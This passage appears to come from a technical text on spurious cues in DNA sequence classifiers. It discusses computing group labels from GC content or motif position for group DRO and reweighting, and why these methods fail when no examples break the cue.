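Almost none of this evidence concerns the cues that matter most for sequences. The four standard benchmarks contain photos and English text, and none has a positional cue. Negation words in MNLI are a compositional cue, but a simpler one than the k-mer frequencies of a genome.

Group labels would be easier to obtain for DNA than for photos. People have to label the background of a photo, whereas a program can compute the GC content of every sequence, or the position of a known motif, with very little computation. Researchers could divide these values into ranges and use them as groups for balancing, group DRO or tuning. For example, ten ranges of GC content and two classes would make twenty groups.

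The methods would still need examples that are exceptions to the cue. In the toy dataset from the first section, every positive has GATA at the centre, so the group "positive with GATA elsewhere" is empty and reweighting cannot increase its influence. Last-layer retraining could use a small set of new strings with the motif moved, but only if the earlier layers respond to GATA in other places. A convolutional network's filters probably would, but a fully connected network may have learned to detect GATA only at the centre.
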